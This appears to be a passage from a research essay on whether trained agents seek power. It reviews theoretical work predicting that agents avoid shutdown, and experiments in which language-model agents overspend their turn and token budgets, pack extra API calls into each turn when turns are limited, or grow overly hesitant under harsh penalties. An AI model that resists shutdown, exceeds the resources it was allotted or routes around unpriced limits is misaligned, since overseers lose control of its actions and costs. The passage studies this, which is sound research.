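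Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that capable reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce agents that optimise their reward function. Reward changes the network during training, but the network won't necessarily pursue reward in new situations. Turner and Tadepalli accept this point in a footnote. When they apply their results to trained agents, they rely on a weaker speculation, that different reward functions would train different internal goals into the agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

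In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define a training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and then faces a new situation in which it can either shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

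Raising a cap after training also creates a new situation, which we can analyze similarly (derived here). Suppose training with 2 units fixed the values that the agent gives to three rooms, the best of which is worth r. With 3 units the agent can also reach four rooms that take all 3 units to enter, and training left their values open. If those values are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − r⁴ at least one of them exceeds r, and the agent uses its whole budget to get there. This probability is about 94 percent for r = 0.5, 34 percent for r = 0.9, and zero for r = 1. So the prediction depends heavily on how well training satisfied the agent's goal within the old cap, which is left out of a count over all seven rooms.

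### Language-model agents that can see their budget

The experiments in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* give some idea of what trained agents do when they can see their balance. The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 language models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most experiments used AppWorld, where an agent does everyday digital tasks by writing code that calls simulated apps. Others used BabyAI, a gridworld described in text. A budget limited the number of turns, API calls or generated tokens, with a separate agent for each type of budget. At every turn, the agent saw its total and remaining budget.

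This setting is close to a budget-augmented MDP, although the agents observed only part of their environment and most of the training methods let them exceed their budget.

Showing the models their remaining budget was not enough to keep them within it. With a budget of 36 turns in AppWorld, the original 9B and 4B models completed only 37 and 19 percent of tasks within the limit. The 9B model exceeded its token budget in more than half of episodes. After further training that rewarded only task success, the agents spent about the same amount whatever budget they were shown.

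Agents learned to adapt when their training reward also took the budget into account. They generally used more turns and tokens when the stated allowance was larger, most clearly on hard tasks. Their use of API calls depended much more on task difficulty than on the allowance. None of this looks like hoarding, but it is only weak evidence against hoarding, because any budget left at the end of an episode was worth nothing later.

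Some agents may have been too careful. One training method gave a reward of −1 for any overspending, even if the agent completed the task. This method generally produced the highest compliance, but its success rate within budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. Changing the reward for overspending to zero reduced this gap to 3.3 points. The researchers suggest that the larger penalty made agents hesitant near the limit.

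Training with a hard cap, which cut off every run at the limit, left a gap of 7.6 points. Agents trained this way never see what happens after they overspend, so their perfect compliance during training doesn't show that they have learned to stop. No method produced perfect compliance once the cutoff was removed, and the researchers conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

The reward also didn't fully determine how the agents behaved when they broke the limit. A fixed penalty is the same for a large overrun as for a small one, yet the agents trained with fixed penalties generally had comparatively small overruns. This fits Turner's warning about inferring an agent's goal from its reward function, though agents that usually finish near the limit would produce the same pattern.

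### Doing more in each turn

A limit on turns doesn't count the API calls an agent makes within a turn. In AppWorld, the 9B agents from three of the budget-aware methods made more calls per turn when the limit was tighter, about 1.9 with 10 turns compared with about 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. The agent trained only on task success made about one call per turn at every budget.

In BabyAI, an agent can likewise put several moves into one turn, but it sees nothing new until all of them are finished. One agent with seven turns planned a seven-move trip to a door and sent it as a single block, which saved turns but gave up the information it would have received between moves. It completed the task in four turns.

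But the agents' prompt included an instruction to combine calls, so their behaviour doesn't show that they would look for unpriced means on their own. The instruction can't be the whole explanation, since the agent trained only on task success was given it too, but the researchers didn't test any agents without the instruction. The figures also cover only episodes that finished within budget, and an agent with 10 turns is more likely to finish if it combines calls. This selection could account for part of the difference between tight and loose budgets.

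The results come from one family of small models in simulated environments. Most comparisons use a single training run per method. In one check, three runs of the same method differed by about ten percentage points at intermediate budgets.

The same paper describes two related projects. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that giving search agents more tool calls didn't by itself improve their results, but that telling large models their total and remaining budget could help when combined with strategies for planning and checking. Li and colleagues (2026) instead designed a search procedure that explores less and relies more on what it has already found as the budget runs down.

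### How to test the theorems

These experiments all measure how well agents complete given tasks within a budget, so none of them tests the power-seeking theorems. To test a claim about most goals, researchers would have to keep the environment fixed, permute the goals and count the agents' choices.

The two-door example would make a simple test (proposed here). The prompt would give the value of each of the seven rooms, with the values rearranged between runs so that every ordering occurs equally often. An agent that looks only at the values of the rooms it can reach, even if it is bad at finding the best one, should go right on average in 1/3 of runs with 2 units and 5/7 of runs with 3 units.

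If an agent with 3 units went right much less than 5/7 of the time, something other than the rooms' values must be affecting its choices. Researchers could then move the one-unit charge from the right-hand door to the left-hand one. The agent could still reach all seven rooms, so the predicted share would stay at 5/7. If the shortfall persisted, that would suggest the agent had a habit of going left. If it shrank or disappeared, that would suggest the agent had been avoiding the charge.
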